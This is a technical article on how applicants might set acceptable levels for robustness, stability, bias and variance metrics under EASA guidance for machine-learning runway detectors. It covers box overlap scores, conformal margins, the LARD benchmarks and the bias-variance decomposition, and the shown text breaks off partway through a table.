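# Acceptance criteria for robustness and stability metrics in safety-critical machine vision

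## Runway detection and the demand for acceptable levels

A runway detector is a machine-learning model that finds runways in images from an aircraft's camera. It takes one image at a time and returns a box around anything it classes as a runway, with a confidence score for each box. Aircraft makers want these detectors because many smaller airfields have no instrument landing system (the radio beams that guide an airliner down through cloud), and satellite positioning, the usual substitute, fails under jamming. A camera depends on neither, but the runway has to be visible in the image and the neural network has to recognise it.

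Nobody can show that a neural network will recognise every runway in every light, so the case for approving one for flight rests largely on measurements, such as how often it errs, how much its output changes when the image changes slightly, and how well it performs in fog. These measurements can support or weaken the case only once somebody has decided what results are good enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, leaves that decision to the applicant, the company seeking approval. In its guidance, EASA tells the applicant to set "acceptable levels" for several properties of the model but gives no figures for them.

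### From camera image to guidance

Visual landing guidance is one of the use cases in EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, Issue 02 (March 2024), which draws on a joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean. A typical design has five steps. A camera takes several images a second. A detector draws a box around the runway. A second stage, often another network, processes only the part of the image inside the box and marks the four corners of the runway surface. Software then calculates the camera's position from the pixel locations of the corners. Finally, the guidance function compares this position with the intended approach path, usually a descent of about three degrees, and sends steering cues to the pilot or the autopilot.

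The fourth step is ordinary projective geometry. An airport database holds the surveyed position $(X, Y, Z)$ of each corner, and the corner finder supplies its position $(u, v)$ in the image. The two are related by

$$s\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix} = K\,[R \mid t]\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

where $K$ holds the camera's focal length and image centre, $R$ and $t$ describe which way the camera points and where it is, and $s$ is a scale factor for depth. Each corner yields two equations. Orientation and position together have six unknowns, so four corners give eight equations for six unknowns, and the two to spare let the software check whether the corners fit a runway of the expected shape at all.

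An error of one pixel in locating a runway's corners can cause a large error in the aircraft's estimated position. Suppose an aircraft on a three-degree approach path is 3 kilometres from the near end of a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, and its camera has 4,000 pixels across a 90-degree field of view. The near end of the runway is then 30 pixels wide in the image. If the corner finder places its two corners one pixel too close together, the distance inferred from that width alone is wrong by about 100 metres. The whole runway is about 52 pixels tall in the image, and a one-pixel error in that measurement shifts the inferred height by about 3 metres. At 1 kilometre, the near end is 90 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error in its width changes the inferred distance by about 11 metres.

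A missed runway stops the chain at the second step, because without a box there is nothing to crop. The corner finder then has no input, and the software computes no position. At 20 images a second, one miss leaves a gap of a twentieth of a second, which the guidance function can bridge with its last estimate and the aircraft's motion sensors. A long run of misses leaves the crew without guidance. If the system flags the loss, they know about it and can climb away and try again.

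A false box is harder to notice. If the detector boxes a taxiway or a stretch of road, a corner finder that always returns four points will still do so, and the system will compute a position from them. Often the shape is wrong enough for the two spare equations to reveal the error. But a parallel runway of the same size passes that check. The computed position is then off by the distance between the two runways, and the guidance steers steadily towards the wrong one.

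A badly placed box causes errors at the third step. If it cuts off a corner of the runway, the next stage has to estimate where that corner lies, and the calculated position depends directly on that estimate. A box that is too large does less harm, but it leaves fewer pixels for the runway when the software shrinks the crop to a fixed size. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The guidance stays on despite these errors, pointing slightly or badly off the path. Safety engineers treat such misleading output separately from a loss of function and usually rate it as worse, because nothing alerts the crew to the error.

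### Failure conditions and assurance levels

Aviation regulation concerns the effect of such errors on the aircraft. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, in a given phase of flight, that one or more failures cause or contribute to. For example, undetected misleading guidance just before touchdown is a much more severe failure condition than loss of guidance at 3 kilometres in clear weather. EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, CS-25, classify failure conditions by severity and set a quantitative safety objective for each class, which is the highest average probability per flight hour allowed for a failure condition of that class. Severity also determines the development assurance level (DAL), which specifies how rigorous the development process must be.

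| Severity | Typical effect | Usual objective per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants, a crew near its limits | $10^{-7}$ | B |
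| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A |

The figure for minor conditions is a reference value, and applicants don't have to show by calculation that they meet it. The catastrophic figure seems less exact in light of how it was derived. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems. That gave a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all system causes together. Regulators then assumed, as a round number, that an aircraft has a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the target equally among them to get $10^{-9}$ per hour for each.

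Engineers can measure how often valves and circuit boards break, so an analyst can combine those rates and compare the result with the objective. Software has no such measured rate, because a program does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs in the same state. Any errors are present at delivery and appear only when a particular input triggers them. Regulators have never found a method they trust for estimating how often this happens, and no test campaign can run for the billion hours that a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour suggests. Analysts therefore assign no failure probability to software and rely on the development process instead. ED-12C (DO-178C in the United States), the standard for airborne software, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. Developers write down what the program must do, trace every line of code to a requirement, and test until they have exercised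 all of the code.

Most of this approach doesn't work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained model's behaviour comes from its data, and that nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. The usual measure of test coverage also fails, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. One test case can therefore reach 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about the model's behaviour.

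Once a runway detector's weights are fixed, the same image on the same hardware ordinarily gives the same boxes. Bezzecchi and colleagues are right that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which describes a working group of the European body for avionics standards, mentions the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems, but that phrase is misleading for a runway detector. Chance enters through the images the aircraft meets. Developers expect the detector to get some of those images wrong even when every step of development went well, which sets it apart from conventional software. When engineers find a bug in ordinary code, they fix it. They can retrain a network, but the new version will also have an error rate, and somebody has to decide whether that rate is tolerable.

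EASA's response is learning assurance, its term for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model, from data collection to verification. The definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, requires "a specified level of performance" and "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Learning assurance therefore brings numerical requirements into aviation software assurance, which had long done without them.

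### What Objective LM-02 requires

The Concept Paper sets out these activities as numbered objectives, and those with the prefix LM concern the learning process. Objective LM-02 requires the applicant to capture the requirements for training before training starts. EASA lists eleven kinds of requirement, from the choice of activation functions to the expected performance on each data set. The two most relevant here are "model bias and variance metrics and acceptable levels", which applies only to supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and "model robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels".

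Bias here means the systematic part of the error, which remains when engineers train the model many times and average the predictions. It does not mean social unfairness. Variance is how much predictions for the same image differ between models trained on different samples or with different random seeds.

Stability can describe a trained model or a learning algorithm. A trained runway detector is stable if small, expected changes to the input, such as sensor noise, do not change its output by more than a stated amount. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data, the seed or the settings do not much change the model that training produces. A model is robust if it keeps an acceptable level of performance in adverse, extreme or unfamiliar conditions, such as snow on the runway.

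All of this depends on stating the conditions in which the model has to work, which EASA calls the operational design domain (ODD). For a runway detector, the ODD might cover distances from 500 metres to 6 kilometres, glide angles from 2.5 to 4 degrees, daylight, a minimum visibility, and paved runways with standard markings.

In a short note on compliance, EASA expects the applicant to define and document the acceptable levels, which "generally depend on the use case". For stability, the size of the perturbation should be representative of the ODD. The applicant must also confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service, which is sensible because measured levels apply only to the model that was tested.

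The sentence about perturbations ties the noise to the ODD, which prevents an applicant from making almost any detector look stable by adding noise too faint for a real camera to produce. It also means the applicant must find out how noisy the camera is at dusk, or how much the image blurs when the airframe shakes. The levels belong in the planning documents so that the applicant commits to them before seeing results. A limit chosen afterwards, to sit just below whatever the model achieved, would provide no evidence of safety.

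LM-02 only sets the levels. The work of measuring against them falls to later objectives:

- **LM-07:** weigh bias against variance when choosing the family of models, and show that the training process is reproducible.
- **LM-08:** show that the estimated bias and variance of the chosen model meet the requirements set under LM-02.
- **LM-11:** analyse the stability of the learning algorithm.
- **LM-12:** verify the stability of the trained model across the whole ODD.
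- **LM-13:** verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions.
- **LM-14:** use the test data to check the promised bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation.

Of these, only LM-08 explicitly refers back to the requirements. An applicant could read LM-12 and LM-13 as requiring tests and a report but no pass mark. LM-10, a more general objective, removes most of that doubt because it requires the trained model to be tested against its requirements, and EASA says these tests should focus on those from LM-02. IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness checks on the version of the model that will run on the aircraft's computer.

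A larger gap is that EASA offers no test for whether an applicant's chosen level is justified or merely convenient. Under LM-09, the applicant measures the model's performance on the test data and feeds the result back into the safety assessment, which covers failure conditions and probabilities. Performance figures, such as the share of runways missed, can therefore at least be related to the table of severities above. The objectives on bias, variance, stability and robustness contain no such link. An applicant who writes that the box may shift by up to 5% under sensor noise meets the wording of LM-02, even if the 5% has no connection to landing safely.

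### The rules in December 2026

LM-02 is guidance, and EASA describes the document that contains it as neither definitive nor detailed. LM-02 can still have force, because EASA can write the objectives into a Certification Review Item, the document in which it settles with a single applicant how a novel feature will meet the rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has done so for the first machine-learning applications from several manufacturers.

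EASA is preparing formal rules for AI in aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments, and a second proposal was still to come that would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

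Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, but the Act does not give numbers for that level. In a September paper, EASA (2026) used nearly the same words when it suggested that Asian and Pacific aviation authorities ask applicants how they verified the model "at an appropriate level of performance".

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and advanced automation that may operate with no human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes another new provision, under which an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level, though never for the most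 catastrophic failure conditions. In September, EASA still listed Issue 03 as a proposal and Issue 02 as the latest completed issue. Citations of LM-02 should include the issue number, since the wording and numbering of objectives can change between issues.

Industry is writing its own standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its American partner SAE International calls ARP6983. It would describe a machine learning development process that European and American regulators could accept, as they accept ED-12C for software. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December. A companion document on use cases was to follow in mid-2027.

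The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, learns from individual projects before it writes general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the first of these projects, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The FAA also worries that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, including its expected error, the confidence in its outputs and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. This approach is close to LM-02 and, like it, leaves applicants to choose the numbers.

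The assurance level is the most immediate constraint on a runway detector. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no machine learning in items at level A or B, and that the first release of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D because the working group could not agree on guidance for higher levels. Misleading guidance close to the ground, in cloud and with no independent check, could well be hazardous or catastrophic. A detector that is the sole source of such guidance therefore has no route to approval in Europe for now. The realistic candidates are detectors that advise a pilot who can see the runway, or that work alongside other equipment able to detect their errors. For these, the relevant objectives are $10^{-5}$ per flight hour for major conditions and $10^{-3}$ for minor ones. These hourly rates apply to effects on the whole aircraft, while the detector's errors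 occur on individual images.

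## Scoring a runway detector's output

To relate errors on single images to an hourly rate, one must first decide whether the detector was right on each image. A predicted box almost never matches the true one to the pixel, so the decision depends on how much error to allow. Runway studies have borrowed their conventions from general object detection, where a box that roughly fits the object is usually good enough. Landing is more demanding because the next stage processes only what is inside the box.

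### Overlap and coverage

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when two boxes coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Intersection over area (IoA) divides the shared area by the area of the true box alone. With $P$ for the predicted box and $T$ for the true one,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|},\qquad \mathrm{IoA}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|T|}$$

IoA reaches 1 only when the predicted box contains the whole true box. Enlarging the predicted box can lower its IoU but never its IoA.

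Take the runway and camera from the earlier example, with the aircraft 1 kilometre out, on the centreline and with its wings level. The runway fills a box about 90 pixels wide and 80 tall, and its two near corners lie in the bottom corners of that box. Here are three possible predictions:

| Predicted box | IoU | IoA | Runway corners inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge 4 pixels too far right, other edges exact | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3 |
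| Every edge 5 pixels too far out | 0.80 | 1 | 4 |
| The whole image (4,000 by 3,000 pixels) | 0.0006 | 1 | 4 |

The first box has the best IoU but cuts off a corner of the runway. Zouzou (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Autonomous Vision-Based Landing*, a master's thesis written at Airbus, notes that the position calculation needs at least three corners. Having only three can leave more than one possible position and no spare equations for checking the runway's shape.

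The third box contains the whole runway but is useless. If the software shrinks the 4,000-pixel-wide image to 640 pixels, the near end of the runway goes from 90 pixels wide to 14. A landing function therefore needs a box that both covers the whole runway and fits it tightly. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) accept a detection only if its IoA is 1 and its IoU reaches a set minimum. They call such a detection "robust", but EASA uses the word differently.

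### What counts as a miss

To count errors, evaluators pair predicted boxes with true ones and accept a pair if its IoU reaches a matching threshold. An accepted pair is a true positive (TP). A predicted box without a partner is a false positive (FP), and a true box without one is a false negative (FN), or miss. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

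Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of runways that the detector finds.

Most evaluators set the matching threshold at an IoU of 0.5. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, chose 0.7 for vision-based landing because a safety-critical use needs more accurate boxes. The effect of the higher threshold depends on distance. At 6 kilometres, the example runway is only 15 pixels wide, and a correctly sized box shifted 3 pixels to one side has an IoU of 0.67, which is a hit at 0.5 but a miss at 0.7. At 1 kilometre, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.94, which passes both thresholds.

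The detector's confidence threshold also matters, since raising it removes both false and true boxes. Developers often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Dario and colleagues arrived at 0.695 this way. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed runway and a false one have different consequences for a landing.

Their images came from LARD, the main public collection for this task. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built most of it from Google Earth views. Their generator uses the virtual camera's position to calculate where the runway corners fall in each picture and label them automatically. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, plus 103 frames from real landings that people labelled by hand. An image in LARD may fall outside a given ODD. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images against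 the range of aircraft positions and attitudes in their own ODD, and only 64% fell within it.

YOLOv5-nano, a very small detector trained on images of 22 runways, had a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781 on the 2,212 synthetic test images. About 20% of the images contained an error. (With one runway per image, that recall implies errors in nearly 22%, so the figures may come from slightly different settings.) Some of the misses may be boxes around the right runway with an IoU, such as 0.6, too low to count as a match. Each of these counts as both a false positive and a miss, so the recall doesn't show that the detector overlooked more than a fifth of the runways. A miss probability therefore means little without the matching and confidence thresholds.

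### Average precision

Benchmarks usually avoid choosing a confidence threshold by combining results over all of them. The evaluator ranks every predicted box by confidence and recalculates precision and recall after each one. Zouzou gives an example with three runways and five predicted boxes:

| Confidence | Match? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
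| 0.8 | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | no | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the smoothed curve of precision against recall. Smoothing gives each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or beyond. In the example, the smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.67 and 0.75 from there on. An older version of AP averages the smoothed precision at 11 recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), which gives (7 × 1 + 4 × 0.75) / 11, or 0.91.

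Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes, so it equals AP for a detector whose only class is "runway". mAP50 is calculated at a matching threshold of 0.5, and mAP50:95 is averaged over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

The last false box in the table doesn't affect the score, and a hundred more below it wouldn't either, because the detector has already found every runway by then. False boxes that rank below the true ones therefore have almost no effect on AP. But *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) points out that an aircraft has to fly with one fixed confidence threshold. Whether those false boxes appear in flight depends on where the developer sets that threshold.

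### Adding a calibrated margin

If a detector tends to trim the runway, the obvious remedy is to enlarge its boxes. Conformal prediction is a method for working out how much to enlarge them so that they contain the truth with a chosen frequency. It treats the trained model as a black box and makes no assumption about the shape of its errors. For boxes, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect labelled images that the developers did not use for training (the calibration set) and run the detector on them.
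2. Pair each true box with a predicted one and measure how far the true box sticks out on each side. For the left side this error score is $\hat{x}_{\min}-x_{\min}$, the predicted edge minus the true edge, which is positive when the prediction cuts into the runway.
3. For each side, sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take number $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha/4)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the failure rate the developer will tolerate. This score is the margin for that side.
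4. In use, move each side of every predicted box outwards by its margin.

The enlarged box then contains the whole true box with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. On each side of the box, the new image's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ errors, so the chance that it exceeds the $k$-th calibration error is at most $\alpha/4$. The box fails if any of its four sides falls short, and by the Bonferroni correction the probability of that is at most the sum of the four chances, $\alpha$. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* and note that it holds however the errors on the four sides are related.

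The correction is conservative because errors on different sides often occur together. On road scenes from the KITTI data set, Ries and colleagues set a coverage target of 60% and got 75%. When they made the margins grow with the detector's uncertainty estimate, average IoU rose from 75% to 80% and coverage fell to 72%, still well above the target.

The size of the calibration set limits how small $\alpha$ can be. Once $k$ exceeds $n$, no calibration error is large enough to serve as the margin, so $\alpha$ cannot go below $4/(n+1)$. With 1,852 calibration boxes, the limit is about 0.2%. Guaranteeing a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per box would require 400,000 calibration boxes.

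Exchangeability is a strong condition for a landing system. Successive video frames of one approach look alike, so if the detector cuts off part of the runway in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Zouzou accepts the assumption for separate images but not for a video stream, where she regards conformal prediction as a tool for evaluation only. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) left at least three seconds between the images they took from each video to weaken this dependence. Calibration images must also come from the same conditions as the images in service, and a change of weather or camera can violate this requirement.

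Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average, as *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. Overall coverage of 70% could mean 90% close to the runway and 50% far from it. Calibrating separately for each class of object gives a guarantee for each class. Developers could do the same for bands of distance, but each band would have fewer calibration boxes.

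Adding a margin to the predicted box also doesn't help when the detector misses the runway. In the railway study, predicted boxes fully enclosed 10.6% of the signals that the detector found. Fixed margins raised this to 92.1%, against a target of 90%, but the calculation excluded missed signals. If a detector finds 95% of runways and its boxes fully enclose 70% of those, it encloses about two thirds of all runways.

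Andéol, Mossina and colleagues partly fill this gap by calibrating the confidence threshold and then the margin. One of their rules limits how often the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are objects, but it doesn't check where the boxes are, so a box around a taxiway would satisfy it. Their guarantee holds only if the user fixes the tolerated error rates before looking at the calibration data, much as LM-02 requires acceptable levels to be set before training.

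*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes another relaxation, which guarantees coverage of a share of the object's pixels instead of the whole box. This suits runways badly because a predicted box can contain most of the true box and still miss a corner, as the first box in the worked example does at 96%.

### Conformal mAP on runway images

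Zouzou and colleagues applied the full-box method to two small detectors, YOLOv5-small and YOLOv6-small. They trained both on 11,546 synthetic LARD images and validated them on another 2,886, where mAP50 was 0.995 and 0.990. They used 80% of LARD's 2,315 test images for calibration and the rest for evaluation, with $\alpha$ set to 0.3. One version of the margin is a fixed number of pixels, and the other is a fixed fraction of the predicted box's width or height.

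They also introduced conformal mAP (C-mAP), which counts a match only if IoU reaches the threshold, as in ordinary mAP, and IoA equals 1. Coverage in the table is the share of enlarged boxes that contain the whole true box.

| Detector | mAP (%) | C-mAP (%) | Coverage (%) | Average margin (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.9 | 0.8 | | |
| YOLOv5, fixed margin | 92.7 | 56.9 | 77.1 | 8.8 |
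| YOLOv5, proportional margin | 96.2 | 55.8 | 75.9 | 12.2 |
| YOLOv6 | 98.1 | 1.3 | | |
| YOLOv6, fixed margin | 95.1 | 55.8 | 75.7 | 7.0 |
| YOLOv6, proportional margin | 96.7 | 52.7 | 73.9 | 9.9 |

Even a good detector should show a drop similar to the one from 96.9 to 0.8. Training pulls each predicted edge towards the true one, so an edge falls just inside the runway box about as often as just outside. If the errors on the four sides were independent, all four edges would fall outside in only one image in 16. When Zouzou and colleagues relaxed the IoA condition and averaged over thresholds from 0.8 to 1, the unmodified YOLOv5 scored 46.9, so many of its boxes evidently cut off only a little of the runway. Whether a small cut matters depends on whether it removes a corner.

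C-mAP is also lower than the share of runways that the boxes enclose. A box that fails to enclose its runway counts as both a false positive and a missed runway. If these failures are unrelated to confidence, precision stays near the coverage rate $c$ throughout the ranking and recall stops at $c$, so the average precision is about $c^2$. Coverage of 77.1% gives 59%, close to the measured 56.9%, and the estimate is about as close for the other three enlarged versions. An applicant who set the acceptable level at a C-mAP of 90% would in effect require coverage of about 95%.

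The proportional version has larger average margins because it adds many pixels to the large boxes of nearby runways. Zouzou and colleagues interpret the larger average as a sign of lower confidence in the model, but both versions enlarge the boxes of the same detector, so the difference can't reflect confidence in the model. Fixed margins reduce IoU most for distant runways. At 6 kilometres the example runway fills a box of about 15 by 35 pixels, and adding 5 pixels on every side cuts the IoU of a perfect prediction to 0.47, below the usual matching threshold. This probably explains why the fixed margin lowered YOLOv5's mAP by four points and the proportional margin lowered it by less than one.

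The experiment shows that the method works as the theory predicts, but not that either detector is fit for landing, because an $\alpha$ of 0.3 allows the box to cut off part of the runway in three of every ten detections. About 96% of the test images are synthetic, so the measured coverage is weak evidence of coverage on real camera images. The same runways probably appear in both the calibration and the evaluation images. Dario and colleagues put all images of a runway in either the training set or the validation set, because they found images of the same runway too similar to split at random.

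### LARD 2.0

The first LARD dataset had one labelled runway per image and relied on Google Earth for its synthetic views. But airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026). The new version has about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at major airports, from three satellite imagery sources (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Half of the airports are used for training and the other half for testing, so a detector cannot score well by memorising runways.

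The same coordinates can fall a few metres apart in different sources, which is enough to make a corner label inaccurate. Bougacha and colleagues therefore took an image of each runway end from directly above in every source and used these images to correct the corner positions. They found the corners in the images with another trained detector, so the labels depend partly on a neural network.

They label a runway "In ODD" if the aircraft is properly placed to land on it: between 6,000 and 280 metres away, within 3 degrees of the centreline, on a path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees steep, and within set limits of pitch, roll and yaw. "Extended ODD" runways exceed at least one limit but stay within twice the allowed range. The test set has 53,610 runways of the first kind and 8,178 of the second. Bougacha and colleagues trained one YOLOv8 detector on In ODD runways only and another on both kinds:

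| Trained on | Runways counted in the test | mAP | mAP50 | mAP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ODD | In ODD | 0.697 | 0.967 | 0.812 |
| In ODD | Both | 0.650 | 0.908 | 0.754 |
| Both | In ODD | 0.627 | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Both | Both | 0.694 | 0.967 | 0.805 |

Raising the matching threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the first detector's score on the same images from 0.967 to 0.812. The choice of which runways to count matters nearly as much. The second detector seems ten points worse on In ODD runways largely because it also finds 95% of the extended runways, which count as false positives when only In ODD runways are scored. The first detector finds 57% of the extended runways.

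Bougacha and colleagues propose an extended score, e-mAP, which includes whichever set of extended runways gives the detector its highest mAP. As defined, e-mAP can never be lower than mAP on In ODD runways alone. The published value for the first detector is 0.688, below its ordinary mAP of 0.697, so the calculation presumably added every extended runway that the detector found instead of searching for the best set. Even when calculated as defined, e-mAP is better suited to comparing models than to accepting one, because it includes the extended runways that most favour the detector.

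In a second experiment they trained eleven YOLOv11 detectors: one on all five image sources, five on a single source each, and five on all sources but one. The last group tests how well a detector works on a kind of image absent from its training data. Training on all five sources gave the best average mAP50, and leaving one out usually lowered it only a little. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, so a high score in one simulator can be a very poor guide to performance outside it. None of the five sources is a real camera, and all the images show clear daylight.

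### Benchmark scores and acceptable levels

A high mAP is good evidence for choosing one model over another, and a low mAP is enough to reject a model. The LARD 2.0 results also show that a detector can find runways at airports that were not in its training data, at least in clear synthetic images. Acceptance criteria require more than this evidence, because they have to limit specific errors in specific conditions.

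A benchmark average depends on the mix of images. LARD 2.0 takes ten images per runway from each of three distance segments and draws the aircraft's position and attitude evenly across the allowed ranges. A third of the images therefore come from the farthest 1,500 metres, where an aircraft at constant speed would spend about a quarter of the approach. In that segment the aircraft may bank by up to 30 degrees, which an airliner on a normal final approach seldom does. The error rate in service could be higher or lower than the benchmark's, and readers cannot tell which from a single average.

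A detector can also have a high AP despite producing many false boxes, as long as they rank below the correct ones. The detector with an mAP50 of 0.967 produced 80,002 boxes on a test set with 61,788 labelled runways, so at least 18,000 boxes matched no label. Some of these may surround real runways that the aircraft was in no position to land on. Because every runway belongs to the same class, a box around the wrong one of two parallel runways counts as correct if that runway has a label.

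The box matters less in some designs. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) uses a detector that predicts the box and the runway's key points in one pass, with no crop in between. It leaves the trained detector unchanged and adds layers that estimate the likely size and direction of each point's error. After calibration on separate data, the position calculation can give less weight to uncertain points. In such a system the box does not have to enclose the whole runway, and accuracy depends on point errors in pixels, which neither IoU nor mAP measures.

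## Bias, variance and the stability of training

The scores so far describe one finished detector. Running the training again would produce a different one, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. A different sample of training images would also change the result. Only one detector will fly, but bias and variance describe the whole range of detectors that the training process can produce.

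### Squared error

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, divided the squared error of a prediction into three parts. Take one image and one number to predict, such as the horizontal position of the runway's near left corner. The label $t$ varies slightly because labelling is imperfect, and the prediction $y$ varies from one training run to the next. With $\bar t$ for the average label and $\bar y$ for the average prediction, the error of a single run is

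$$t-y=(t-\bar t)+(\bar t-\bar y)+(\bar y-y)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The first and last brackets average to zero, the middle one is a constant, and the labelling error on a new image has nothing to do with how training went. All the cross products therefore average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t-y)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(t-\bar t)^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(\bar t-\bar y)^2}_{\text{bias squared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar y)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

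Here are the corner errors from two imaginary training processes, each run five times, with exact labels and so no noise:

| Process | Errors in five runs (pixels) | Bias squared | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8, +1.4, +1.0, +0.6, +1.2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| B | +1.5, −1.3, +0.8, −0.9, −0.1 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Something common to every run of process A, perhaps the way the software shrinks the image, shifts the corner about a pixel to the right. More training images of the same kind won't correct this shift, but they would probably help process B, as would averaging the outputs of several detectors.

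Once a detector is installed on the aircraft, an error due to variance looks the same as one due to bias. The first detector from process B puts this corner 1.5 pixels too far right every time it sees this image, as a biased one would. (Variance here means variation between training runs, not the flicker of a box between video frames.) The difference matters when the developer retrains, for example to add new airports. Another run of process A will probably be wrong by about a pixel again. Another run of process B could be wrong by more than a pixel in either direction, so the old detector's test results on this image are a poor guide to the new one's.

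The split between bias and variance also depends on which quantity the developer examines. At 3 kilometres, one pixel covers 1.5 metres across the example runway. If both near corners shift one pixel to the right, the runway's width in the image is still correct and the computed position moves sideways by about 1.5 metres. If the two corners have unrelated errors like those of process B, the width has a variance of 2.16, or a standard deviation of about 1.5 pixels, which leads to an error of roughly 150 metres in the distance inferred from it. Separate limits for each coordinate don't distinguish these cases. Applying the decomposition to the aircraft's computed position avoids this problem.

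The decomposition also fails to detect some labelling errors. For example, LARD 2.0's image sources disagree by a few metres, and 3 metres is 2 pixels at this distance. If every image of a runway carries the same shift, the average label is wrong. Because the decomposition measures bias from the average label, a detector that reproduced the shift would appear unbiased.

The three parts don't sum to the total error under every measure of error. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) derives the same sum for Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared error. The box error 1 − IoU is not in the family. A Bregman divergence is convex in the true value, so it can't level off, whereas 1 − IoU is 1 for any two boxes that don't overlap, however far apart they are.

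### Hits and misses

For a missed runway there is no predicted position to average. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, replaces the average prediction with the main prediction, which for hits and misses is the commonest outcome among the retrained detectors. Bias is then 0 if the main prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Variance is the share of detectors whose outcome differs from the main prediction. With exact labels and two possible outcomes, the expected error on an image is

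$$\text{error}=B+(1-2B)\,V$$

where $B$ is the bias and $V$ the variance. For ten retrained detectors and an image with one runway, this gives:

| Detectors that miss the runway | Bias | Variance | Error |
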